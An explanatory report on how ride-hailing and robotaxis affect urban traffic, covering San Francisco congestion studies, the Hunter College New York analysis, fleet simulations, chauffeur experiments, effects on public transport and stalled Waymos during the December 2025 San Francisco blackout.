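Evidence showed that traffic and emissions rose with ride-hailing, partly because rides were cheap enough to encourage trips that people would not otherwise have made, according to Ars Technica. Uber and Lyft had arrived in San Francisco saying that they would ease congestion, complement public transport and let people live without a car, according to Mass Transit. A 2014 MIT study also suggested that ride-hailing could reduce car ownership and cut traffic. Ars Technica reports that two of the researchers backed away from that conclusion after seeing the evidence, and expected robotaxis to increase traffic and emissions too.

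The best-known evidence on how ride-hailing affected congestion is *Do Transportation Network Companies Decrease or Increase Congestion?*, by Erhardt and colleagues (2019). They compared San Francisco in 2010, when ride-hailing was negligible, with the city in 2016. Researchers at Northeastern University had collected data on Uber and Lyft trips from the companies' apps, and traffic speeds came from GPS records. Population, jobs and the road network had also changed, so Erhardt and colleagues used the city's travel model to estimate congestion in 2016 with those changes but no ride-hailing.

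On weekdays, the total time vehicles lost to delay rose by 62 percent between the two years. In the version of 2016 without ride-hailing, it rose by 22 percent. The other 40 percentage points, nearly two-thirds of the increase, are the estimated effect of Uber and Lyft.

Other accounts give lower shares. Streetsblog NYC (2026) quotes a report that attributes about half of the increase in congestion over the same six years to ride-hailing, and Ars Technica cites a 2018 study that puts ride-hailing's share of the growth in vehicle miles at almost half. These estimates are not fully independent, because San Francisco's county transportation authority published its own study in 2018 and several of its staff co-wrote the 2019 paper.

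Delay is hard to attribute partly because it grows faster than traffic. Erhardt and colleagues in effect added the new residents and jobs first and the ride-hailing cars last, when the streets were already fuller and each extra car caused more delay. If they had added the ride-hailing cars first, to the emptier streets of 2010, those cars would have accounted for less of the delay, and population and job growth for more. Neither order is wrong, but they divide the 62 percent differently.

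The larger weakness is that nobody could observe San Francisco in 2016 without Uber, so the comparison relies on a travel model. If the model missed something else that slowed traffic, such as more delivery vans or more tourists, that delay could be wrongly attributed to ride-hailing. Still, the model would have to have missed a great deal to explain the whole gap between 22 and 62 percent. It seems fairly certain that ride-hailing made San Francisco's traffic worse, but less certain whether it caused half or two-thirds of the increase.

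The precedent of Uber and Lyft may overstate how much traffic robotaxis will add, because those companies entered a city with relatively few taxis and drew much of their business from other sources. Robotaxis enter cities where ride-hailing is already common. If they mostly take passengers from Uber, each ride adds well under a mile of driving. The receipts from California and Phoenix give some reason to doubt that they do, but not a very strong one.

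### Hunter College's comparison with New York

New York has no commercial robotaxis, and its officials have been deciding whether to allow them. In July 2026, the Sam Schwartz Transportation Research Program at Hunter College, led by a former city traffic commissioner, published a study of their possible effects there. Its partner on the study, Open Plans, campaigns for less driving. *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report* (Nessen, 2026) recounts that the researchers soon retracted their comparison of crash rates, and that the corrected version was much more favourable to Waymo. The traffic analysis does not use crash records, and its main conclusions still appear in the summary in Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*

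Waymo's cars in California drive 0.71 empty miles for every mile with a passenger, compared with 0.49 for Ubers and Lyfts in New York. Including the mile with the passenger, the totals are 1.71 and 1.49 miles, so Waymo's cars drive 14.8 percent more to carry a passenger the same distance.

The 14.8 percent is the gap in total driving per occupied mile, as Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* presents it. But Streetsblog NYC, which shares a parent company with Open Plans, describes it as a "14.8-percent higher 'deadheading' rate", and Vital City describes it as almost 15 percent more empty miles. Empty miles alone are about 45 percent higher (0.71 ÷ 0.49 = 1.45). Total driving is the better guide to traffic, though the 45 percent figure better shows how differently the two fleets run.

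A ratio of 0.71 also implies that 58.5 percent of Waymo's miles had a passenger, more than the 55 to 57 percent at which Abdelhalim's series levelled off. The most likely explanation is that Hunter College used some newer data. Abdelhalim's data stop in December 2025, and the state filings for the first half of 2026 give 58 percent. Hunter College may have included some of those months, but this is a guess because its public summaries don't give the period. With Abdelhalim's figures, Waymo's total would be 1.75 to 1.82 miles for each mile with a passenger, and the gap with New York would be 18 to 22 percent. The 0.71 ratio therefore makes Waymo look better in the comparison than the 2025 data would have.

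The study's next scenario has 2,000 robotaxis in New York. If their trips all came on top of existing taxi and app trips, they would add 293,800 vehicle miles a day, or about 147 per car. That mileage is realistic, because Waymo's whole California fleet, which had a little over 2,000 cars by September, averaged about 301,000 miles a day in the first half of 2026. But the miles would all be additional only if none of the passengers would otherwise have taken an Uber, a taxi or a private car. Even Streetsblog NYC, a critic of the industry, treats this as the less likely case.

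If the robotaxis instead replaced Ubers and Lyfts one for one, the increase would be far smaller, at roughly 38,000 miles a day, or about an eighth of the fleet's 293,800 miles. At 1.71 total miles per occupied mile, the fleet would carry passengers for about 172,000 miles. Ordinary ride-hailing cars would drive about 256,000 miles to do the same work.

### Two cities in one comparison

Waymo's policy manager, writing in Streetsblog USA, calls the comparison a "false equivalence" because it treats California's density as if it were New York's. The objection is fairly strong because the study compares robotaxis in one place with human drivers in another, so the 14.8 percent figure mixes the effect of having no driver with the effect of being in California.

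A fairer test would compare robotaxis and ride-hailing cars in the same place. If the manager's figure of roughly 40 percent empty for ride-hailing holds in California, Ubers and Lyfts there drive about 1.67 miles for every mile with a passenger, and Waymo's 1.71 is less than 3 percent higher. With the same percentage gap in New York, 2,000 robotaxis would add fewer than 7,000 miles a day, not 38,000.

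Robotaxis may not match New York's Ubers so closely, though. Density is probably only part of the reason those cars spend so little time empty. The city's Taxi and Limousine Commission also caps the number of vehicles, which should keep each one busier. If the city allowed a robotaxi fleet on top of the cap, there would be more idle cars on the same streets, and both kinds of car might drive further between passengers.

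### Where 2,000 cars would wait

Parking could matter more than the 14.8 percent, because free spaces in New York are nearly impossible to find, according to Open Plans. According to the study, empty miles rise by 1.5 percent for every one-point fall in the share of waiting time that a car spends parked. That share is 58 percent in California. If it were 33 percent in New York, empty miles would be 37 percent higher. At 25 percent, 2,000 robotaxis would drive about 62,000 more miles a day.

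The 1.5 percent can be reproduced from the California figures. A car that parks for 58 percent of its waiting time moves for the other 42 percent. If it spends one more percentage point of that time moving, its driving between requests rises by 1/42, or 2.4 percent. About 65 percent of Waymo's empty miles come from this driving, and the rest come from trips to pick-ups, which parking doesn't affect. Total empty miles therefore rise by 2.4 percent times 0.65, or about 1.5 percent.

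The study seems to assume that a car with nowhere to park keeps driving at its usual speed. In Manhattan it would often go slower and add fewer miles, but it would still take up road space for as long as it kept driving.

Adding the 62,000 miles to the 38,000 in the replacement case gives about 100,000 a day, so parking would account for most of the increase. Under Hunter College's rule, a fleet that never parked would drive about 36 percent more. Some models produce larger effects, including one cited by Streetsblog NYC (2026) in which barring robotaxis from waiting at the kerb raises their daily miles by nearly 60 percent.

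None of these figures comes from observing robotaxis in New York, and 25 and 33 percent are illustrations rather than forecasts. New York's Uber drivers face the same shortage of parking and still manage 0.49. Some of them probably wait beside a hydrant and move when somebody objects, which a large company would find hard to adopt as a policy. A company could rent garage space instead, and Waymo says it already prefers off-street parking. Whether a company would pay Manhattan garage prices depends on how they compare with the low cost of letting the car drive around empty. The policy manager says the kerb "isn't constrained by the laws of physics, it's constrained by policy", and that the city could issue permits for robotaxis to wait there. Permits would reduce empty miles but take kerb space from other users.

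### How much of New York's fleet?

Waymo also objects to the study's premise that New York's fleet would switch entirely to Waymo, which its spokesman Ethan Teicher told Streetsblog NYC was inaccurate. Waymo had a little more than 3,500 cars nationwide at the time, and New York City alone has more than 100,000 for-hire drivers.

The objection limits the total, but it doesn't change how many miles each ride adds. The 2,000-car example also doesn't require the whole fleet to turn over. Those cars would equal about 2 percent of the number of for-hire drivers in the city, but they would provide more than 2 percent of the rides because robotaxis aren't limited to a driver's shift. At California's rate, they would give about 45,000 rides a day. Vital City puts New York's for-hire trips at roughly 856,000 a day, so the robotaxis' share would be about one in twenty.

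Waymo ran its New York test cars in Downtown Brooklyn and in Manhattan below 112th Street, where customers are plentiful and the streets are already full. A commercial fleet would have good reason to concentrate there too, so the extra driving could be more noticeable than if it were spread over all five boroughs.

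## What would much larger fleets do to traffic and public transport?

Waymo wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. At about 150 miles a day each, they would drive three million miles a day, compared with roughly nine billion for all vehicles in the United States. Nobody can yet observe a city where robotaxis carry a tenth or half of all trips, so most of the evidence comes from computer simulations, plus two small experiments in which researchers lent households a chauffeur. Nearly all of this work suggests there would be more driving, but it is much less clear how much more, or whether traffic would get slower.

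### How a fleet simulation works

A fleet simulation starts with a table of trips, usually built from a household travel survey, listing when and where each trip starts and where it ends. It also needs a road network, with the length and speed of each street, and rules for which car answers which request, how long a customer will wait before giving up and where idle cars go. The computer then works through a day in short steps, moving the cars and adding up the waiting times and miles.

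The researcher also has to assume how many of the trips in the table would move to robotaxis, and this is often little more than a guess. Many simulations assign a fixed share of existing trips to the fleet. They can estimate how much empty driving those trips would need, but they can't show induced travel (trips people make only because travel has become cheaper or easier), because the table contains no new trips.

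A small example shows why such models usually produce fewer cars and more miles. Suppose people in a town make 10,000 car trips a day, each five miles long, and each private car makes three of them, so the town needs about 3,300 cars. Suppose also that 1,000 of the trips fall in the busiest hour, and that each takes a robotaxi 20 minutes, including five to reach the customer. Each robotaxi can serve three customers in that hour, so 333 are enough, or about one for every ten private cars. But if reaching each customer takes an extra mile, the fleet drives 60,000 miles a day, compared with 50,000 for the private cars. Each robotaxi drives 180 miles a day, compared with 15 for each private car.

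*The travel and environmental implications of shared autonomous vehicles* (Fagnant and Kockelman, 2014) models an imaginary city laid out as a grid. Each shared car replaced about eleven private ones, and the miles driven rose by up to 10 percent. *Shared autonomous vehicle fleet performance* (Yan, Kockelman and Gurumurthy, 2020) reports that miles rose by about 13 percent in a simulation of Minneapolis and Saint Paul, largely because of empty driving.

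Real fleets have so far done more empty driving than that. Waymo's cars in California drove about 2.8 empty miles per ride in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the fleet in the example would drive 78,000 miles a day, 56 percent more than the private cars.

### How much depends on sharing rides

Simulation results differ most depending on whether strangers share a car. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, modelled Lisbon in *Urban Mobility System Upgrade* (2015) with self-driving fleets replacing every car and bus trip. When strangers rode together and the metro kept running, the city needed about a tenth of its cars, and the distance driven rose by 6 percent. When each party rode alone and the metro closed, the distance rose by 89 percent. Both increases came partly from moving bus passengers into cars, which the model did in every scenario.

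With enough sharing, the total can even fall. In *Dynamic ride-sharing impacts of greater trip demand and aggregation at stops*, Gurumurthy and Kockelman (2022) simulated a mid-sized American city with a great deal of sharing and found reductions of 27 to 39 percent.

Waymo's cars in California drive about 1.7 miles for every mile with a passenger. To replace private cars without adding miles, they would have to carry an average of 1.7 separate parties on each occupied mile, and somewhat more if picking up a second party means a detour. Waymo's average of 1.4 passengers per trip doesn't meet this requirement, because private cars carry companions too. A simulation that assumes most people will share therefore assumes a large change in what passengers will put up with, perhaps in return for a much lower fare.

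### Models in which the fleet slows the traffic

Some models treat the travel time on each street as fixed, so robotaxis never delay one another or anyone else. Li and Zardini (2026) make this assumption in *Where Should Robotaxis Operate?*, which uses data from Manhattan. In their model, a company chooses which streets to serve and how many cars to run to maximise its profit, and it can leave out unprofitable streets. The model suits a company planning its service but, like the dispatch model of Afèche and colleagues, leaves out the delay to others.

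Gao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Markovian Traffic Equilibrium Model for Ride-Hailing*, include two kinds of crowding. More cars on a street make it slower, and more empty cars on it reduce each one's chance of finding a customer. One formula they give for that chance, when there are plenty of empty cars, is

1 − e^(−*γλ*/*f*),

where *λ* is the number of requests an hour on the street, *f* is the number of empty cars passing in an hour, and *γ* reflects how easily cars and customers match up. If *γ* is 1 and there are 60 requests an hour, 100 empty cars pick up about 45 customers. Two hundred pick up only 52, but they put another 100 cars an hour on the street.

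Gao and colleagues tested the model on several networks, including a simplified version of Chicago's, and found that leaving out congestion could substantially bias estimates of a policy's effects. Each car in their model maximises its own earnings, which describes Uber drivers better than a fleet run by one company. A single company would have some reason to hold back the second hundred cars.

### Households with a chauffeur

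Simulations rely on assumptions about how people would respond to a car that drives itself. Harb, Malik and colleagues (2022) tried to observe that response in *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment* by giving 43 households in the Sacramento region a chauffeur for 60 hours a week. Thirty-four households had a chauffeur for one week and nine for two. The chauffeur drove the household's own car, and could also run errands or take the car home without passengers. Phones and GPS devices recorded how the households travelled in those weeks and in the ordinary weeks before and after.

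The households' vehicle miles rose by 60 percent. Miles the chauffeur drove alone, mostly to pick people up or take the car home, accounted for 47.5 percent of the increase. The figure in the study's summary is more than half, which is true only if it includes rides for children and friends. People made only 3 or 4 percent more trips themselves, but their average trip was 17 percent longer.

The households that had driven least increased their miles most, by 137 percent, compared with 27 percent for those that had driven most. Older participants travelled more at night and visited places they had avoided. The chauffeur halved the one-hour commute of one person who had relied on public transport because a disability prevented them from driving. In a traffic model, all of these extra miles would count as a harm, although some probably mattered a lot to the people who travelled them.

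*Projecting travelers into a world of self driving vehicles* describes an earlier pilot that also offered 60 hours of chauffeur service in a week, to 13 households in the San Francisco Bay Area. The chauffeured car's miles rose by 82 percent in the pilot and by 114 percent in Sacramento. The 60 percent figure is lower because it covers all of a household's driving, and the households used their other cars less.

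Both samples are small, and the Sacramento participants weren't typical. Eighty-eight percent had a degree, and two-thirds said they couldn't wait for self-driving cars. About a third said they had moved some activities into the chauffeur week, although their total travel in the weeks before and after did not differ significantly from their travel in a 2018 survey. Without trips that began or ended outside the region, the increase falls from 60 to 44 percent. Other biases probably made the measured increase too small. Seventy percent said they would have used a real self-driving car more, and several had avoided trips so as not to inconvenience the chauffeur.

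These results are harder to apply to robotaxis. The households paid for fuel and parking but not for the chauffeur, so an extra trip cost them little. A robotaxi passenger pays a fare for every ride and may have to wait for the car. A robotaxi also would not drive home to avoid a parking charge, though it does drive empty to its next customer or depot. Excluding the miles that chauffeurs drove alone, the households' mileage still rose by 33 percent. That figure is probably a better guide to how robotaxi passengers might respond, but still too high if robotaxis charge anything like a normal taxi fare. The households' use of ride-hailing fell by 58 percent, so people who own self-driving cars may not use robotaxis much.

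### The 2026 review of forecasts

Naz and Mattingly (2026), civil engineers at the University of Texas at Arlington, pooled 26 earlier studies in *Navigating the Future of Transportation*. The average forecast was a 5.95 percent increase in vehicle miles, according to Lopez (2026) in *The promise of self-driving cars hits a traffic snag*. The average increase was about 5.3 percent for shared automated cars and about 6.9 percent for the rest.

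These averages are much lower than the 60 percent in the chauffeur experiment, but they don't necessarily contradict it. If a tenth of a region's households got self-driving cars and drove 60 percent more, while everyone else drove as much as before, the region's total would rise by about 6 percent. Regional models can also include the delays that discourage some of the extra trips, while an experiment with 43 households is too small to cause delays.

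Individual forecasts vary far more than the averages suggest. Harb and colleagues list earlier forecasts ranging from 1 to 79 percent. A team in Vienna that reviewed several dozen modelling studies estimated that widespread private ownership of self-driving cars would raise vehicle miles by 15 to 59 percent, according to Mobility Lab. The consultancy Fehr & Peers tested nine regional models and found increases in all of them (*How Will Autonomous Vehicles Influence the Future of Travel?*). The forecasts therefore fairly consistently show an increase, except for those that assume a lot of sharing. But an average over different cities, adoption rates and fares doesn't predict what will happen in any one city. Given this spread, the gap between 5.3 and 6.9 percent is too small to show that robotaxis would add less traffic than private self-driving cars.

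Streetsblog USA's *Study: AVs Will Super-Charge VMT* quotes Mattingly as saying that even such modest increases would be "completely sufficient to break the road" by jamming key intersections. A formula that traffic planners have long used gives a rough check:

travel time = *t*₀ × (1 + 0.15 × (*v*/*c*)⁴),

where *t*₀ is the time on an empty road, *v* is the traffic and *c* is the road's capacity. Suppose a trip takes 10 minutes on an empty road and 11.5 when traffic equals capacity. With 6 percent more traffic it takes 11.9 minutes, so the delay grows by about a quarter but the whole trip by only 3 percent. This is some way from breaking the road. The formula describes a stretch of road, though, and a queue at an overloaded junction keeps growing for as long as more cars arrive than leave. Mattingly's warning is more plausible for those junctions than for the network as a whole.

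The review also warns about empty miles. Streetsblog USA, quoting the paper's phrase "an inadvertent VMT catastrophe", reports that they could as much as double the distance an average city's population drives in a day. A doubling would need very wide adoption and cars that drive a larger share of their miles empty than Waymo's do now. If every car trip in a city moved to a fleet that drove 42 percent of its miles empty, and nobody travelled more or shared a ride, total driving would rise by about 72 percent. Nobody expects a switch that complete soon, but the figure shows how much the 5.3 percent average depends on limited adoption, repositioning on emptier streets or fleets that drive fewer empty miles than Waymo's.

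### Riggs's critique

*Are We Modeling but Not Measuring VMT for AVs?* (Riggs, 2026) is the most direct challenge to this literature. Riggs classified the studies behind the review (25 by this count) and found mostly simulations, synthetic demand and travel surveys from before ride-hailing was common. Many of the studies assume that automation makes travel cheaper or less tiresome. If a model's travellers respond by travelling more, as they normally do, the forecast will show more miles. Riggs argues that this systematically inflates the results, and that few of the studies use observed data on passengers, prices or occupancy.

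The criticism of the method seems right. A simulation that assumes people mind an hour in a car half as much will produce longer trips, but those trips are not separate evidence for the assumption. The size of the effect also depends on the fare. Suppose a half-hour drive costs $6 in fuel and wear, and the driver values time at $18 an hour. The trip then costs $15, including $9 of time. If the driver switched to their own self-driving car, could work or rest on the way, and minded the time half as much, the cost would fall to $10.50. But if a robotaxi charged $20 for the same trip, the total would be $24.50, and the more pleasant ride would not lead this person to travel more. Forecasts for private self-driving cars may therefore be of very little use for predicting the effects of robotaxis until fares fall a long way.

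Riggs's evidence supports a narrower conclusion. Starting in 2023, the share of Waymo's miles driven empty fell from about 63 to 44 percent, which Riggs presents as a sign that fleets adapt. But the state filings show that empty miles per ride hardly fell after the first few months, and that most of the later improvement came from longer rides. The filings also can't show whether passengers would otherwise have stayed at home, so they don't test the assumption about induced travel.

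Some forecasts would show more traffic if the simulations used Waymo's measured figures. In simulations of shared fleets in Chicago and in Bloomington, Illinois, the cars drove roughly 14 and 17 percent of their miles empty. At 15 percent, a fleet drives about 1.18 miles for each mile with a passenger, well below Waymo's 1.7. Riggs proposes a minimum standard for the operating data that future studies should use. That would help, particularly if companies also had to survey passengers about how they would otherwise have travelled.

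### Does an automated car use less road?

More miles would not necessarily slow traffic if automated cars used the road more efficiently. A lane's capacity depends on the time between one car and the next. If a car passes every 1.8 seconds, the lane carries 3,600 ÷ 1.8 = 2,000 cars an hour. A lane full of cautious robotaxis, each 2.2 seconds behind the one in front, would carry only about 1,640.

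CleanTechnica (2016) describes modelling in which a lane carries twice its normal volume if every car has cooperative adaptive cruise control. The system lets cars exchange signals and follow one another closely, with a gap of 0.9 seconds in the example. But a car can safely follow that closely only if the car ahead also sends signals. If traffic is randomly mixed and a share *p* of cars have the system, only a share *p*² of all cars can use the short gap. When half the cars have the system, a quarter can use it.

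The table works this out for two assumptions about the gap that an automated car leaves behind a human driver. The gaps are illustrative.

| Share of cars automated | Cars per lane per hour, with a 1.8-second gap behind human drivers | With a 2.2-second gap behind human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 25% | 2,060 | 1,980 |
| 50% | 2,290 | 2,150 |
| 75% | 2,780 | 2,630 |
| 100% | 4,000 | 4,000 |

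Most of the gain comes after half the cars are automated, and if they keep cautious gaps there is a slight loss at first. *Autonomous vehicles could potentially cut DFW congestion*, an account of research at Southern Methodist University, describes a model of the Dallas–Fort Worth region in 2045 that shows a similar pattern. Traffic delay fell by 33 percent when every car was driverless, and the benefits were smaller when 25 or 50 percent were. A robotaxi fleet that makes up 5 percent of the traffic would be far below the share needed for most of the gain. Even at high shares, rival companies' cars would have to exchange signals reliably, and *Environmental Impacts of Automated Vehicles*, a white paper from UC Davis, cautions that nobody knows whether the technology will be safe enough for very short gaps.

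Automated cars can smooth traffic even when they make up a much smaller share of vehicles. On a busy road, when one driver brakes a little too hard, the next brakes harder, and the slowdown can grow into a jam with no obvious cause. In a 2017 experiment at the University of Arizona, researchers put one self-driving car among human drivers circling a track. Braking fell by 98 percent and the cars covered 14 percent more distance, according to Fortune (2022). A robotaxi on an ordinary street may not have the same effect, because the track had a single lane and no junctions, and the researchers were using the car specifically to prevent such jams. One of the researchers, Work, cautioned that smoothing can't remove congestion when more cars are using a road than it can hold.

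These benefits also depend on where the cars drive. Fehr & Peers expects capacity to rise first on freeways, because cars will leave shorter gaps and weave less. *The Applications of GIS based Megaregion Transportation Planning Model* (2024) covers the Texas Triangle, which includes Dallas–Fort Worth, Houston, San Antonio and Austin. In its model, extra capacity reduced congestion outside the metropolitan areas, but congestion increased inside them because demand was high and traffic patterns were complicated. Robotaxis mostly operate in cities, where delays at junctions and behind stopped cars may matter more than the gaps between moving cars.

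Mattingly expects more miles of driving to worsen congestion in Dallas–Fort Worth unless some travel moves to other times of day, while the SMU model predicts less delay there. Both could be right at different stages. If traffic grows by 6 percent and capacity by 14 percent, the figure for a half-automated fleet in the table's first column, the planners' formula gives about 25 percent less delay. If traffic grows by the same amount but capacity doesn't change, the formula gives 26 percent more delay. I would put little weight on the capacity gains for the next decade or so, when most cars will probably still have human drivers.

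### Buses and trains

In the Sacramento experiment, trips by public transport fell by 71 percent during the chauffeur weeks, the largest drop for any means of travel. People stopped using it for commuting and for long journeys, such as to San Francisco, and commuters often sent the car home to avoid paying for parking downtown. But only nine of the 43 households had used public transport in the ordinary weeks, so the percentage reflects a few people's choices. Walking trips fell by about 13 percent, but the change in walking's share of trips was not statistically significant.

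Forecasts for whole cities are usually less drastic. Howell and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Multilevel Impacts of Emerging Technologies on City Form and Development* that if automated travel became much cheaper and less tedious, public transport would lose about 14 percent of its passengers, and walking and cycling would fall by about 11 percent.

Evidence on how ride-hailing affects public transport is mixed. *Is Uber a substitute or complement for public transit?* (Hall, Palsson and Price, 2018) found that Uber raised ridership at the average American transit agency by about 5 percent after two years. *Understanding the Recent Transit Ridership Decline in Major US Cities* (Graehler, Mucci and Erhardt, 2019) found that bus ridership fell by 1.7 percent, and heavy rail ridership by 1.3 percent, for each year after ride-hailing arrived. Robotaxis could plausibly raise or lower ridership,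 depending on the city and the fare, because people may take them to a station that was too far to walk to, or instead of the train.

A loss of passengers can lead to further losses. If an operator that loses 14 percent of its passengers cuts service in proportion, a bus that came every 10 minutes comes about every 11.6, and the average wait for someone who turns up at random grows from 5 minutes to 5.8. If each 1 percent cut in service then drives away another 0.5 percent of passengers, and the operator keeps cutting to match, the losses are roughly 14 + 7 + 3.5 and so on, which add up to 28 percent. On these assumptions, people without an alternative lose more than a quarter of their buses, though the decline stops well short of the collapse that critics sometimes predict. A city can prevent this decline by paying to keep the service running. Robotaxis that add to congestion also slow down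 buses in mixed traffic, but not trains on their own tracks.

Robotaxis might instead bring passengers to trains. Huang, Kockelman and Garikapati (2022), in *Shared automated vehicle fleet operations*, simulated a shared fleet that took people to and from stations, and total vehicle miles fell by about 3.6 percent. The fleet combined shared rides with close links to public transport, but a company seeking the most profitable trips may offer neither. Naz told Lopez that cities should avoid pricing or regulating automated cars in ways that draw people away from public transport, walking or cycling.

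### Where people choose to live

If commuting becomes easier, some people may move further from work, where they can afford a larger home. There is some experimental evidence that people travel further when travel is easier. People given chauffeurs for a week took longer trips, and the number of trips between 20 and 50 miles rose by about three-quarters. A week is too short to show whether people would move house, so the evidence for sprawl comes from models and surveys. *Spatial and welfare effects of automated driving* (Gelauff, Ossokina and Teulings, 2019) models the Netherlands and estimates that moves to the suburbs would raise vehicle miles by roughly 5 to 25 percent.

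Sprawl seems a more serious risk with private self-driving cars than with robotaxis, because a robotaxi passenger pays for every extra mile. At $2 a mile, living ten miles further from work would add $40 a day in fares, or $10,000 over 250 working days. Few people would save that much on rent. At 50 cents a mile it would add $2,500 a year, and many people might consider moving.

Robotaxis may even attract people to city centres, where cars are close by and rides are short. Guo and Huo (2023), in *Residential Location Selection in First-Tier Cities in China under Shared Autonomous Vehicle Conditions*, found that most survey respondents in China's largest cities were more inclined to move downtown if shared automated cars were available. Survey answers about moving house are weak evidence, and Chinese city centres differ considerably from American ones. In the Dallas–Fort Worth model, relocation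 also reduced the total hours vehicles spent on the road when every car was driverless.

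## What happens when robotaxis stop in the road?

Robotaxis can also slow traffic by stopping in the road. Most stops are short and bother only the people directly behind. The worst cases of the past year happened when a single cause, such as a power cut or a huge crowd, stopped dozens or hundreds of cars in one city on the same evening. Some of those cars stood in front of buses, fire engines and an ambulance.

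### How a car asks for help

A robotaxi often stops in a lane because its software cannot determine whether it is safe to go on. When a traffic light has lost power, for instance, Waymo's cars treat the junction as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns in the order they arrived. Sometimes the software also sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that the car may cross, and the car waits for a reply. Waymo (2026) told the CPUC that replies usually come promptly.

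According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), remote assistants answer specific questions from the cars' software, which can reject their suggestions. They don't steer the cars or watch them continuously. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that they work from centres in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, but that only a team based in the United States can move a stopped vehicle.

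Other companies also rely on remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes the answers that seven American companies gave to a Senate inquiry in early 2026. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour, while staff at the other companies generally only advise the car. All seven refused to disclose how often their staff step in.

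Stopping when in doubt makes sense for a single car because it lowers the risk of a crash, but it delays the people behind it. A quick answer from a remote assistant can also be wrong. The Senate report cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from an assistant.

A stopped car causes more trouble at an emergency, where dealing with it takes a firefighter away from the response. San Francisco's firefighters first walk up to the car and try to direct it with hand signals. If that fails, they talk to the company through a speaker and microphone on the outside of the car. If the company can't move it remotely, it may release control to a firefighter, who drives it away.

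### Why many cars stop at once

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That is plenty on an ordinary day. The company was giving about 400,000 rides a week, or 40 a minute. At Hubbard's figure of four requests per 100 rides, the assistants would get about 1.6 requests a minute in total. If cars needed help independently of one another, ten or more requests would arrive in the same minute only about once every three months. This estimate is rough because it applies a later figure for California to the whole fleet.

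A power cut causes the same problem for many cars at once. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 requests arrive each minute and that 70 staff each take a minute to answer one. The queue then grows by 30 cars a minute and reaches 300 after ten minutes. A car that joins at that point waits more than four minutes.

With 60 requests a minute, the same staff would keep up and hardly any car would wait long. A service can therefore work well for months and then fail within minutes once demand exceeds what its staff can handle. The time each answer takes matters just as much. If 100 requests came in each minute and were harder, taking two minutes each, the staff would answer only 35 a minute, and 650 cars would be waiting after ten minutes.

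A robotaxi waiting for an answer can also lengthen the queue, because it blocks the cars behind it and some of those may be robotaxis that then request help too. Sam Gebler, president of the San Francisco firefighters' union, said in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) that when the first robotaxi in a line can't determine how to proceed, the rest get stuck as well.

### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

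On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation left nearly a third of San Francisco without power. Two filings to the CPUC, one from Waymo and one from SFMTA, give the fullest account of what the robotaxis did that day. SFMTA, which runs the city's Muni buses and trains, wrote its *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) also on behalf of the fire, police and emergency management departments.

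Some traffic lights were dark from about noon. Firefighters who reached the substation at 2:20 p.m. had to move a Waymo that was blocking traffic so that other crews could get in. Waymo says that its cars had no notable trouble at dark junctions in these first hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above normal, replies slowed, and some cars waited at junctions. The sun had just set, which may have made unlit junctions harder to read, although Waymo doesn't give this as a reason.

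At 5:14 p.m., dispatchers sent an ambulance towards Natoma Street and 7th Street, and a disabled Waymo blocked it on the way. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services at 5:28 and again at 5:55. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The filing contains no information about the patient.

At 5:32 p.m., firefighters went to a burning building near Grant Avenue, and the city told robotaxi companies to avoid the area. It messaged them again at 5:37. The first crew arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo blocked another unit on its way there. A dispatcher called Waymo about the car and was still on hold at 5:53.

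Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline and spent 2 hours 36 minutes on them, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. Dispatchers had no time to spare that evening, because the city's emergency call centre was handling about 40 percent more calls than on an average day, most of them unrelated to robotaxis.

The hotline had also failed six months before the blackout, during a much smaller event. On 8 June 2025, during another activation of the city's emergency centre, dispatchers called it five times and spent 38 minutes on the line without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem after the mayor sent a text message. The company therefore had some warning before the blackout.

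Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m., but the city received most of its reports about stopped cars between 6 and 8 p.m. Suspending the service stops new rides but doesn't move cars that are already stuck.

### Counting the stopped cars

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos drove in the affected area at some point, and they had 1,593 stoppage events. The state defines a stoppage event as a stop of at least two minutes in which the car can't continue without outside help. The cars averaged about two such stops each, though some probably stopped several times and others never. Several accounts treat the 1,593 events as separate cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and the county transportation authority, SFCTA, describes over 1,500 stalled ones.

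More than 96 percent of the 1,593 stops ended when the car drove on by itself. In the other 62 to 64, depending on the source, a person fetched the car. Each stop lasted at least two minutes, so the cars stood still for at least 53 hours in total.

That total is a poor measure of the obstruction and could overstate or understate it. Waymo points out that it may include cars waiting in ordinary traffic jams or behind another stationary vehicle, and some of the cars that staff fetched were parked out of the way. But many stops may have lasted far longer than two minutes. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic.

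The city made its own count from calls to its 311 information line and the 911 emergency line, and from reports by fire officers and Muni drivers. It found 42 separate incidents involving robotaxis between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. About a quarter of the 42 involved more than one robotaxi, and reports of a fifth of them mentioned emergency services. In seven, a stationary Waymo blocked a Muni vehicle, and one Muni vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

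A sevenfold rise is large, but it is measured against only one earlier Saturday. People stuck at a dark junction may also be quicker to report a stopped robotaxi than people who can drive around it. Undercounting is probably the larger error, though. SFMTA says that its staff put running the service ahead of filling in reports, and that controllers heard of more blocked Muni vehicles than were recorded. There was also only about one reported incident for every 38 of Waymo's stops, either because most stops bothered nobody enough to call or because most of the people affected were too busy to report them.

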